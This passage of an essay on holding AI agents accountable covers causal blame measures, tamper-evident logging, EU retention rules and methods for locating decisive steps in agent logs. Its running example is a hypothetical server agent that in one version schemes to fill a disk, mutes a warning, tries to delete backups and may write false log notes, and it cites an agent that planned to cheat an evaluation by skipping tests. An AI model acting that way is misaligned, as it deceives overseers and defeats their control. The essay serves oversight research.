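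Their second measure, the degree of blame, is more useful for the fault-based thresholds. It is the expected degree of responsibility of an agent's act, given what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose that on day 9, with the debug files already on, the agent thought there was a 10% chance of a 150 GB import, a 10% chance of a 300 GB import and an 80% chance of no import. Its blame for the postponement is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.15. An agent that gave imports no chance has a blame of 0.

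Calculating blame from an agent's actual beliefs would excuse an agent that never checked. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use what the agent should have believed instead. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, although the literature documents this well. The doctor's blame is 0 when calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs, but high when calculated from the beliefs a proper check would have produced. An operator who adopts a negligence threshold needs the second calculation.

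### Testing the agent's conduct as a whole

The bar is a rule about agents, so the enforcer doesn't have to judge each step separately. It can replace everything the agent did with other conduct and ask whether the emergency still happens. In the 300 GB case, undoing both acts leaves 1,105 GB on a 1,200 GB disk, and the emergency doesn't happen. The agent's conduct is therefore an ordinary but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the enforcer doesn't need to imagine any contingencies.

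The agent also gains nothing by dividing its conduct into more steps. Du and Chen similarly designed their system so that an agent's score doesn't depend on how it splits its output across messages. Sardianos and colleagues use joint removal for groups of agents. When several agents could each have caused the harm, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them reveals the effect.

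Testing the agent's conduct as a whole is also much less work than testing combinations of acts. Twenty acts have more than a million possible combinations. Halpern proves that deciding whether even a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Testing the whole conduct requires only one comparison with an alternative, although the enforcer still has to work out what that alternative would have led to.

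The drawback is that an agent's conduct includes the useful things it did. Suppose ordinary growth was only 105 GB because the agent had been compressing old records, which saved 150 GB. Without anything the agent did, the total would be 1,255 GB (805 + 150 + 300) on a 1,200 GB disk. The disk would fill anyway, so the agent passes the test, even though it could have both compressed the records and installed the expansion. Whether the useful work should excuse the rest depends on what the enforcer substitutes for the agent's conduct.

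### Compared with what?

This choice of baseline matters most for omissions. Suppose the expansion happens only if somebody starts it, so postponing it means leaving it undone. The table ignores the compressed records and shows what happens under several baselines.

| Baseline | Import of 150 GB | Import of 300 GB |
|---|---|---|
| No agent; an engineer installs the expansion | 955 on 1,200: fits | 1,105 on 1,200: fits |
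| The same agent, doing nothing | 955 on 1,000: fits | 1,105 on 1,000: full |
| A competent agent with no need for the debug files | 955 on 1,200: fits | 1,105 on 1,200: fits |
| A competent agent whose engineer needs the files | 1,075 on 1,200: fits | 1,225 on 1,200: full |
| The same competent agent during a ban on hardware changes | 1,075 on 1,000: full | 1,225 on 1,000: full |

The agent's conduct caused the emergency, in the but-for sense, wherever the data fits under the baseline.

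To compare the agent with no agent at all, the enforcer has to guess who would have done the work instead. If the firm would have used an engineer, the expansion would probably have gone ahead. If nobody would have looked after the disk, there would have been no expansion, and the first row becomes the same as the second.

An agent that does nothing is easier to define, but it makes a poor standard for comparison. It never starts the expansion, so the actual agent's failure to start it makes no difference and can't count as a cause. An operator who deployed an agent to keep the disk from filling would then have no complaint against one that ignored the disk. The result would also depend on a default setting in the scheduling software. If the expansion were scheduled to go ahead unless somebody stopped it, it would happen under the do-nothing agent, and the actual agent's decision to postpone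 it would count as a cause.

If the baseline is a competent agent, the omission counts as a cause when that agent would have installed the expansion. This fits the three server stories quite well. The scheming agent and the careless one both departed from the baseline. The third agent kept the files because an engineer needed them and postponed the expansion because of the ban, as a competent agent would have done. The emergency would have happened with a competent agent too, so the third agent didn't cause it in the sense that matters for the bar.

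Halpern and Pearl give the example of a hospital with 100 doctors, where the one assigned to treat Billy forgets to do so. If the model has a variable only for the assigned doctor, that doctor's omission is the cause of Billy's staying ill. If it also has variables for the other 99, any of whom could have given the medicine, their omissions become causes too. By the same reasoning, every engineer with permission to expand the disk would have caused it to fill. Du and Chen avoid this by counting an omission only when the agent had a duty to act that was registered in advance. An operator could adopt that rule by listing which agents must keep disk space free, and how much.

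The competent-agent baseline has partly served as a test of fault. One could reasonably object that this confuses fault with causation, which the Enron annulment committee wanted kept apart. Du and Chen report duty, breach, causation and harm separately, which makes it possible to find that an agent broke a rule but the breach changed nothing. The fourth row with the larger import is such a case. If the agent carelessly postponed the expansion, it did something wrong, but a competent agent would have faced the same full disk. The enforcer can use the competent-agent baseline and still record the breach, provided the operator wrote the standard down beforehand.

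### When another cause was waiting

Testing the agent's whole conduct fails when something else would have caused the same emergency soon afterward. Suppose a disk has 100 GB free. At noon the agent writes a 150 GB copy of a database and the disk fills. At one o'clock a customer's import would have filled it anyway. Without the agent's conduct, the emergency would still have happened an hour later, so under the but-for test the agent did not cause it.

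Halpern and Pearl's standard example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, yet Suzy's throw is plainly the cause. Halpern's modified definition gets this right by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so without Suzy's throw the bottle wouldn't have broken. Likewise, an enforcer who holds fixed that the import didn't fill the disk will find that the agent's copy did. This works only if the model has a variable that records which write filled the disk and the enforcer has evidence to set it.

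The enforcer could instead describe the emergency more precisely. Halpern and Pearl discuss heavy April rain that delays a forest fire from May to June. The rain didn't cause the fire, but it caused the fire to happen in June instead of May. In the same sense, the agent caused the disk to fill at noon instead of one o'clock. That hour could matter a great deal if somebody could have used it to approve deleting backups. But every file the agent wrote brought the emergency forward by a fraction of a second, so the operator should count a change in timing only if it removed a real chance to get approval.

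### The muted warning

The equation for the disk leaves out the muted warning because nobody knows whether staff would have responded to it. To account for the warning, the enforcer needs a probability. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the act, given that both occurred.

Suppose the firm has records of 200 earlier low-space warnings. Agents muted 100 of them, and the disk filled in 40 of those cases. Staff saw the other 100, and the disk filled in 10. Let p1 be the risk with muting (0.4) and p0 the risk without it (0.1). The excess-risk formula is

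probability of necessity = 1 − p0/p1 = 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75

On these figures, there is a 75% chance that leaving the warning on would have prevented the emergency. This chance is above 50% whenever muting the warning more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubled risk as a criterion for legal responsibility.

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that the muted and unmuted cases were otherwise alike in their risk. It also assumes monotonicity, meaning that muting a warning never prevents an emergency. Without monotonicity, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

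Confounding is the more likely problem, since agents probably mute warnings most often on busy servers that keep setting them off. To check, the firm could run a trial in which nobody mutes anything. Call the share of disks that fill in the trial q. Combining the trial with the earlier records, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

- lower bound: (share of all cases that ended in an emergency − q) ÷ (share with both muting and an emergency), or 0 if that is negative;
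- upper bound: (1 − q − share with neither muting nor an emergency) ÷ (share with both), or 1 if that is larger.

Suppose q is 0.20. In the records, 50 of the 200 cases ended in an emergency (0.25), 40 had both muting and an emergency (0.20), and 90 had neither (0.45). The lower bound is (0.25 − 0.20)/0.20 = 0.25. The formula for the upper bound gives 1.75, so the bound is capped at 1. With monotonicity, the answer is exactly 0.25. A 20% rate without muting means 40 full disks out of 200, and 10 of those come from the cases without muting, so 30 of the 40 disks that filled after muting would have filled regardless.

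The correction can also raise the estimate. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, against 14 of 1,000 without it, so the excess-risk formula gives a 0.125 probability that the drug caused a given death. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sets of figures puts both the lower and upper bounds on the probability of causation at 1, so the drug certainly killed the people who chose to take it and died.

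If the response to a warning is really random, the probability of necessity can be higher than the excess-risk formula gives. Watson and Beckers (2026) show in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that it equals 1 − p0 when chance remains even after every cause is known and there are no hidden causes. For the muted warning, that would be 0.9 instead of 0.75. The excess-risk figure is lower because it counts the full disk as evidence that this was a hard case, which staff might have failed to fix even if warned. The full disk is not evidence of this if the response was pure chance. Tian and Pearl's general bounds hold either way.

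For the server, 0.75 seems the better starting point. Whether someone would have responded between day 15 and day 21 probably depended on ordinary facts, such as who was on call and whether that person had ignored similar warnings. An enforcer who can find those facts should rely on them before using averages from other servers. The enforcer could also test some of the alternatives by experiment.

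### Objections to the definitions

The most serious objection is that the verdict depends on who draws up the model. Halpern shows that adding variables for how an outcome came about can turn part of a cause into a full cause. In the 300 GB case, an enforcer could add variables recording whether the disk filled because of the files alone, the postponement alone or both. Each act would then be a cause under the modified definition too. Halpern and Pearl accept that closely related models can give opposite answers, but regard this as a strength because people can then argue about which model describes the situation better, as lawyers already do. That is a fair reply for a court, where both sides can argue, but a control system with twelve minutes has nobody to argue the other side. The operator should therefore choose the variables and the baseline before any emergency.

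Another complaint is that nobody has shown any of these definitions to be correct. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to do so and thinks the best test is whether a definition is useful. Comparing the definitions with people's judgements hasn't settled the matter either. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which a modified version of Chockler and Halpern's score predicted how people assign responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did. But Sardianos and colleagues cite a study that found no formal measure consistently matching people's judgements. Staff will find it hard to accept a refusal based on a verdict that seems absurd to them, though an operator doesn't need a definition that fits every hypothetical puzzle.

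Some critics distrust counterfactuals altogether. Watson and Beckers mention the statistician Philip Dawid, who questions whether many causal problems need them and stresses how much they assume about unobserved responses. The manufacturer in Tian and Pearl's lawsuit calls them purely metaphysical. An operator who agrees could forbid agents to mute capacity warnings and withdraw the exception from any agent that does, whether or not the muting made a difference. The enforcer would then only have to show that the agent muted the warning, but an agent could lose the exception over a warning that nobody would have read.

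## What has to be recorded, and for how long

To enforce even a plain ban on muting capacity warnings, the operator needs a record that the agent muted one. The tests of cause and fault require far more information, which the operator has to start collecting on day 1, before anyone knows an emergency is coming.

### Working back from the questions

The table lists what the log would have to contain in the server case, and what an enforcer couldn't establish without it.

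| What to record | Example | What the enforcer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | The command that turned on the debug files | What the agent did |
| State of the systems it acted on | The daily size of each folder on the disk | Whether the disk would have filled anyway |
| Text the agent saw | The low-space warning on day 15 | Whether it knew of the danger |
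| Memory carried between sessions | A note that the debug files are on | Whether it could have remembered them |
| Identity of the agent and its model version | A change of model on day 10 | Whose conduct is in question |
| Tasks passed to other agents | "Stop these alerts", sent to a second agent | Who was behind the muted warning |
| Messages to and from people | The engineer's request for debug files | Whether the agent had a good reason |
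| Actions considered or attempted but not taken | A blocked attempt to delete backups on day 5 | Whether it wanted the backups gone |
| Duties and deadlines | "Expand the disk on day 9" | Whether it left something undone |

Much of this matches what Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers and operators to keep for incident investigators. They recommend storing the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with timestamps and version identifiers, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Counterfactuals depend on those earlier states. An enforcer who knew only the total on day 21 couldn't work out how full the disk would have been without the debug files. (Running the agent again from day 1 would require a much fuller copy of the system.)

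Ezell and colleagues also want a record of what the agent attempted, including actions that failed. If the server agent had tried to delete the backups on day 5 and the permission system had blocked it, a reviewer would judge everything it did afterwards differently.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. Their list includes every read and write to the agent's memory, the full chain of delegation and the messages between agents. Memory matters because an agent that starts a new session on day 9 may know about the debug files only from a note it saved on day 1. The agent was careless if the note was there and it didn't open it, but probably not if another program had erased the note. The enforcer therefore needs the agent's memory as it stood on day 9,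 and Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping a full copy of any memory that the agent can change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that existing agent memory systems may not support this kind of tracing.

The order of events matters too. Whether the agent was reckless could depend on whether it muted the warning before or after it learned of the import. Timestamps may give the wrong order, because clocks on different machines can disagree by more than the time between the two events. A recorder can avoid this problem by numbering entries as they arrive, although entries may not arrive in the order the events happened.

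### Events that leave no entry

If the agent misses the disk expansion scheduled for day 9, its action log contains nothing for that day. The gap could mean that nobody had to expand the disk, that the agent forgot, or that the recorder missed a command.

An operator can distinguish these cases by recording duties as well as actions. The record of each duty states who must do what, by when, and how to check that it was done. A separate program then checks the disk on day 10, finds that its capacity is still 1,000 GB, and logs an unmet duty. Du and Chen's rule on registered duties requires a list of duties like this.

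The debug files present a similar difficulty. The agent issued one command on day 1, and the database software then wrote 120 GB with no further action from the agent. A recorder that logs only the agent's tool calls would capture the command and the server's reply, but none of the growth. To connect the growth to the command, the enforcer has to trace the files to the program that wrote them, the program to the setting that made it do so, and the setting to the agent's command. The first two links come from the server's own logs, so the operator has to keep those as well.

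### Hash chains and outside anchors

A log is weak evidence if the agent, or anyone else with an interest in the outcome, can rewrite it. The usual protection relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing a single character of the text produces a very different code, and finding another text with the same code should be practically impossible.

In the server case, a hash chain would work like this:

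1. On day 1 the recorder writes "agent turned on debug files" and computes the hash of that entry.
2. The entry for day 9 contains the day 1 hash. The recorder computes a hash of the whole day 9 entry, including the hash inside it.
3. The entry for day 15 contains the day 9 hash, and so on.

Suppose someone later edits the first entry to say that an engineer turned on the files. The entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the day 9 entry. The forger can correct the day 9 entry, but this changes that entry's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the day 15 entry. The forger therefore has to rewrite every later entry in the log.

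A forger who controls the whole log can rewrite the chain and recompute its hashes so that the result looks consistent. The recorder can guard against this with an outside anchor, periodically sending the latest hash to a place the forger can't alter, such as another company's server or a public blockchain. A rewritten chain produces different hashes, so it no longer matches the anchored copy.

The chain and the anchor together prove that nobody has altered the entries since the last anchor, but not that the entries were true or that every action reached the recorder. If the agent wrote "an engineer asked for this" on day 1 and no engineer had, the chain would preserve the lie. The recorder should therefore copy the engineer's request from the messaging system and the disk's size from the server, rather than rely on the agent's account of either.

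### What Agent Flight Recorder costs

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and measured a prototype of such a system, with about 1,500 lines of Python that intercept an agent's tool calls. Each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the rules a program checked it against, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent consulted, the software versions, and who delegated the task.

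The prototype groups entries into batches, 100 at a time in most of the tests. It hashes the entries of a batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash M is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, allows someone to prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying seven other hashes instead of the whole batch. The system then links each batch t to the one before:

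R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two codes end to end. The 32-byte value R(t) goes to a public blockchain with a pointer to the previous value, but the log's content stays private.

The team tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and checked which layers of protection detected the change.

| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With batches | With batches and anchor |
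|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a rival history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. There were no false alarms. These results mostly confirm that the mathematics works as designed, and don't measure how well the system would resist a determined attacker.

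In tests on synthetic events, the full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes to record a typical entry, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one entry in a hundred closed a batch and took around 30 milliseconds. At the fees the team assumed, anchoring 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

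If the server agent produced one entry a second, it would make 1.8 million in three weeks. They would take up less than 1 GB, and anchoring them would cost about $42 on the cheaper network. A batch of 100 entries would close every 100 seconds, so someone who took over the machine could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of entries without detection. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds but cost ten times as much.

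Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't aim for a complete record, and an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace. Once an attacker controls the machine, nobody can trust the new entries. An operator could also delay anchoring on purpose, so somebody has to check that the anchors arrive on time. They suggest running the recorder's gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders that its software is unmodified. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built such a version.

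Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, as long as the agent can't change that storage. A firm investigating its own agent therefore probably doesn't need a blockchain. A public anchor becomes useful when the parties distrust each other and haven't agreed on a third party. The customer whose import filled the disk, for example, might not accept the firm's own records as proof that the agent behaved reasonably.

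### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific legal duties on logging. Article 12 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of these systems to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same duty for organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or user controls, and data protection law can change the period.

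As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed their August 2026 start. Pustozerova and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order operators under its supervision to keep any data it needs to check compliance.

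An agent that looks after a firm's database servers would probably fall outside these duties. A system can count as high-risk by being a safety component, but under the new regulation, systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation are not safety components.

Even where the duties apply, they require less than would be needed to meet the bar. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the three articles don't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. An operator could therefore comply with a log that doesn't contain the answers to most of the enforcer's questions.

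### Six months and the slow emergency

Keeping logs for six months is enough for an emergency that takes 21 days to build, but it can be too short for a slower one. Suppose the disk has 300 GB free, the firm's data grows by 0.5 GB a day and the debug files grow by 1 GB a day. The disk fills after 200 days, and an operator who deletes logs after six months has already lost the entry that explains where the files came from. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the same concern about attackers who compromise an agent gradually, since the logs may be gone before anyone notices. The Enron tribunal traced Argentina's problem back over a decade.

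The retention period limits the look-back window. An operator who promises to examine a year of conduct but keeps logs for six months can examine only the last six months.

It would be better to base how long a record is kept on how long the action's effects last. For example, the operator could keep the record of a changed setting until someone reverses the change, and for a fixed period after that. The control system could also suspend all deletion as soon as an agent invokes the exception. Ezell and colleagues similarly propose a default retention period that developers and operators extend when an incident needs investigation. The period would be longer from the start for agents that have risky tools or tasks.

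Operators can't rely on the company supplying the model to have a backup of their records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing.

When records are missing, one side has to bear the doubt, as the investors did in *LG&E*. A sensible compromise is to hold a gap against the agent only when the agent could have caused it. This keeps an agent from benefiting when it loses its own records, and from being denied the exception because the operator deleted them on schedule.

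### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes a document survives without a record of who wrote it. For example, instructions that several agents wrote together may end up in an email without their names. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to work out which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. An auditor who holds all the keys checks which one best fits each stretch of the finished text and marks where the best fit changes.

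With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, while language models using only the text got fewer than 33% right. The team also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and asked a language model which agent was responsible for the failure. The model was right at most 4% of the time without the hidden signal, 21% to 24% with it, and 33% to 54% when the names were left in. The method therefore recovers only part of what a proper log would have provided.

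The agents must also have used the method from the beginning, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal. Nian and colleagues don't address deliberate forgery. A greater drawback for the bar is that most of the relevant conduct consists of short commands, which probably contain too few tokens to carry a reliable signal. The method might help identify which agent wrote a misleading note in a shared memory, but not which one muted a warning.

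### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers disagree about whether to keep it. Pustozerova and colleagues want to save all of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder because its form varies between models and versions, because it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because suppliers may forbid customers from logging it.

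An intention threshold would be very hard to apply if the record left out the agent's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. If the server agent had written down a plan to fill the disk, that would be just as revealing.

The same text can clear an agent. In the innocent version, the agent calculated on day 9 that use would reach 925 GB, and a reviewer can check that calculation against what the agent knew at the time. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) distinguishes testable explanations like this one from stories that rationalise an outcome afterwards. If the enforcer asks the agent on day 21 why it postponed the expansion, the answer may well be such a story.

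Written reasoning is incomplete evidence, because what a model writes doesn't always match the process that produced its action. An operator who uses a negligence threshold depends less on written reasoning.

### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough for all this would contain customers' data, employees' messages and perhaps passwords. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that replacing names with codes offers limited protection, because attackers can sometimes work out who the people are. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that keeping such detailed logs conflicts with the legal principle of data minimisation, and warn that an attacker might provoke an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information in its report.

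Keeping a record doesn't mean showing it to everyone. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry's content with its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives only three keys. This limit holds only while the operator cooperates, since a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it. To erase content, the operator destroys the batch's key, and the hash chain stays intact because it contains only a hash of the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying the key satisfies European privacy law in every case. Pustozerova and colleagues would also record the credentials that an agent used, but it would be safer to store an identifier for each one, so that nobody could use a stolen log to gain access.

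At one 512-byte entry per second, the log entries add up to about 16 GB a year. The text the agent reads takes up far more space. An agent that called its model every ten seconds with 200 KB of text would read 36 GB in three weeks, nearly half of the 75 GB shortfall in the server story, so the log should not be kept on the disk the agent manages. Much of each call usually repeats the previous one, so storing only the new text would save most of that space.

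An operator could therefore keep the entries for years and delete the bulky text after some months. The hash of the deleted text would remain in the log, so if the engineer still had a copy of the original request for debug files, the enforcer could check that the copy matched the message the agent received.

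## Tracing an emergency back through a long record

At one entry a second, the server agent's log holds about 1.8 million entries by day 21. Only three of them record the agent turning on the debug files, postponing the expansion and muting the warning. An enforcer can search for such entries by following dependencies backwards from the full disk to what wrote to it, then to what caused those writes, and so on. Or the enforcer can give the record to a language model and ask which agent was responsible and which step was decisive.

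### Following dependencies backwards

Security investigators have a similar problem when they find a suspicious file on a hacked computer and want to know how the intruder got in. King and Chen (2003), in *Backtracking Intrusions*, describe a tool that works this out from a log of operating system events. Each event links a source to something it may have affected, such as a program to a file it wrote, or a file to a program that read it. The search has four steps:

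1. Start a graph with the suspicious file and the time when somebody noticed it.
2. Read the log backwards, from the latest event to the earliest.
3. If an event affected something already in the graph, and did so before the time noted there, add the event's source and note the time of the event.
4. Stop at the beginning of the log.

The times matter because a file can't have influenced anything a program did before reading it.

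The table applies this search to a shortened log of the server case, starting from the full disk.

| Day | Event | Does the search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent changes the database program's settings file | Yes |
| 1 | The database program reads the settings file | Yes |
| 1 to 21 | The database program writes 120 GB of debug files | Yes |
| 9 | The agent changes the date in the expansion schedule | No |
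| 15 | The agent changes the settings of the warning program | No |
| 21 | The database program receives the customer's data and writes it to the disk | Yes |

The search leads from the disk to the database program, then to its settings file, then to the agent's command on day 1. It never reaches the postponed expansion, even though the log contains the agent's change to the schedule. No program read the new date and then did something to the disk. The postponement mattered because the expansion didn't happen, and the search can only follow links between events that did. It misses the muted warning for the same reason.

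If the operator records duties, an enforcer can find the postponement by starting a second search from the unmet duty logged on day 10. That search leads to the schedule and then to the agent. Without a list of duties, this method will usually miss an agent that causes emergencies by leaving things undone.

The search can also return far too much. Suppose the database program handles 10,000 customer requests a day. The operating system's log shows requests arriving and data going to the disk, but not which request led to which write. To be safe, the search has to treat each write as depending on everything the program received earlier. By day 21, that is 210,000 requests. Security researchers call this dependency explosion, and any program that runs for a long time can produce it.

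An AI agent is such a program, and anything it has read may have influenced its next action. A search that reaches one of its later actions therefore also brings in every message, file and web page it read before that action.

King and Chen used filters to cut the graph down, for example by hiding files that no program changed during the period under investigation. Another remedy is to divide a program's activity into units, such as one per request, so that each write depends only on the request the program was handling. For a full disk, the enforcer can more simply rank the sources by how many gigabytes they added, which makes the debug files and the import stand out from the ordinary requests. But the ranking doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason to turn on the debug files.

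### Asking a language model to read the record

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test of the other approach. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and run up to 130 steps.

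The correct answer for each log is one responsible agent and one decisive step. Three experts divided the logs among themselves, marked the agent and the step, and wrote down why. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model to find the answer:

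- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

With GPT-4o, the all-at-once method named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average, the best of the three methods. The step-by-step method was best at finding the decisive step, but found it only 14.2% of the time. When the model did not have the correct answer to the original task, all three methods found the step in the short logs less often than random guessing would, which the team put at 19.1%. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three found almost none of the decisive steps.

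An enforcer might manage with a rougher answer. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the correct step 43% of the time, which would at least give a human reviewer a place to start reading. The agent score also matters more for the bar than for debugging, since the enforcer first needs to know whether the agent contributed at all. But judging fault requires identifying the step, because what the agent knew on day 1 differs from what it knew on day 15.

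### Fuller records and trained models

Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of those logs. Their own test, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with the full input to every step and descriptions of the agents and their tools. A model that could look things up in the full record found the decisive step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. Letting it also rerun the system from a suspected step raised that to 33%.

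In runs of Magentic-One, one of the three systems, early mistakes were much harder to find. The model found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the log but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error may have no visible effect until much later. The bar may therefore be hard to meet, since it mostly covers what an agent did long before the trouble started.

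Other researchers have trained models specifically for this work. The main obstacle is the shortage of labelled failures, since experts need about half an hour to label each log. *AgenTracer* (2025) creates its own. It inserts an error into a successful run, and if the run then fails, that error is the decisive step. For runs that had already failed, it corrects steps to find the decisive one. The team used the resulting labelled failures, more than 2,000 in all, to train a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters.

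Inserted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program to rank the steps of a run by the words and word fragments in them. The program found 90.9% of inserted errors, but only 27.1% of the decisive steps in TraceElephant's natural failures. It still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after the content words were hidden, which suggests that inserted errors have a recognisable style. On agent systems it had not seen in training, its overall score was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% from always naming the last step.

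In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) train their method only on failed runs, without step labels, though they use some labelled runs to tune its settings. The method first uses a language model's internal representation of each step to give a high score S to steps that fit poorly with patterns common to most steps. This score alone tends to pick out late symptoms instead of the original mistake. For example, the disk errors filling the server's log on day 21 would look far more alarming than a settings change on day 1.

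To correct for this, the method passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

adjusted score of a step = S + γB

B is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much the language model draws on the earlier step when processing them. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much B affects the earlier step's score. On the short Who&When logs, this correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%.

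*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) combines dependency tracing with a model's judgement. Conversation logs don't usually state which earlier message a decision relied on, so it uses a model to estimate this. For the most likely links, it then checks whether the later step used the earlier information correctly, repeated an existing error or introduced a new one. The links alone changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points on four sets of logs. Checking how agents used the information added another 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four.

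Narrowing the record first also seems to help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out unlikely steps before asking a model for its verdict improved all six methods tested. An enforcer with 1.8 million entries could filter them by dependency tracing, add the unmet duties, and give the model only the resulting list.

The table shows how often different methods found the decisive step on Who&When. Where a paper gives results both with and without the correct answer to the original task, the table uses the result without it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) collected the AgenTracer figures in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*.

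| Method | Short logs (up to 10 steps) | Magentic-One logs (up to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompting method from Zhang and colleagues | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| *AgenTracer* | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 54.0% | 31.0% |

The comparison is rough, because the teams used different models and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the logs. Still, accuracy on both sets has at least roughly tripled since 2025. A method that is wrong about two times in three on the longer logs can help an operator decide where to look, but the operator shouldn't refuse an emergency exception based on its output alone.

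### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif questioned whether scores like these show that a method has understood the log at all. They tested agents that handle requests from simulated airline and shop customers. Whether a run succeeds depends only on the final state of the company's database, so the researchers could check mechanically where each failed run went wrong:

1. Carry out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and save the result as the target.
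2. Go through the failed run and, after each step, test whether the correct actions could still produce the target.
3. If the answer changes from yes to no at some step, that step is decisive.

Of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had such a step. Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task, so there was no harmful act to find. By convention, these runs are labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

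A rule that always names the last step is therefore often right, even though it ignores the content of the record. On three sets of runs with many omissions, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than the rule on all three because it tended to name an early cause. Much of the gap came from a different definition of the decisive step. When the researchers told another model that the give-up point counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

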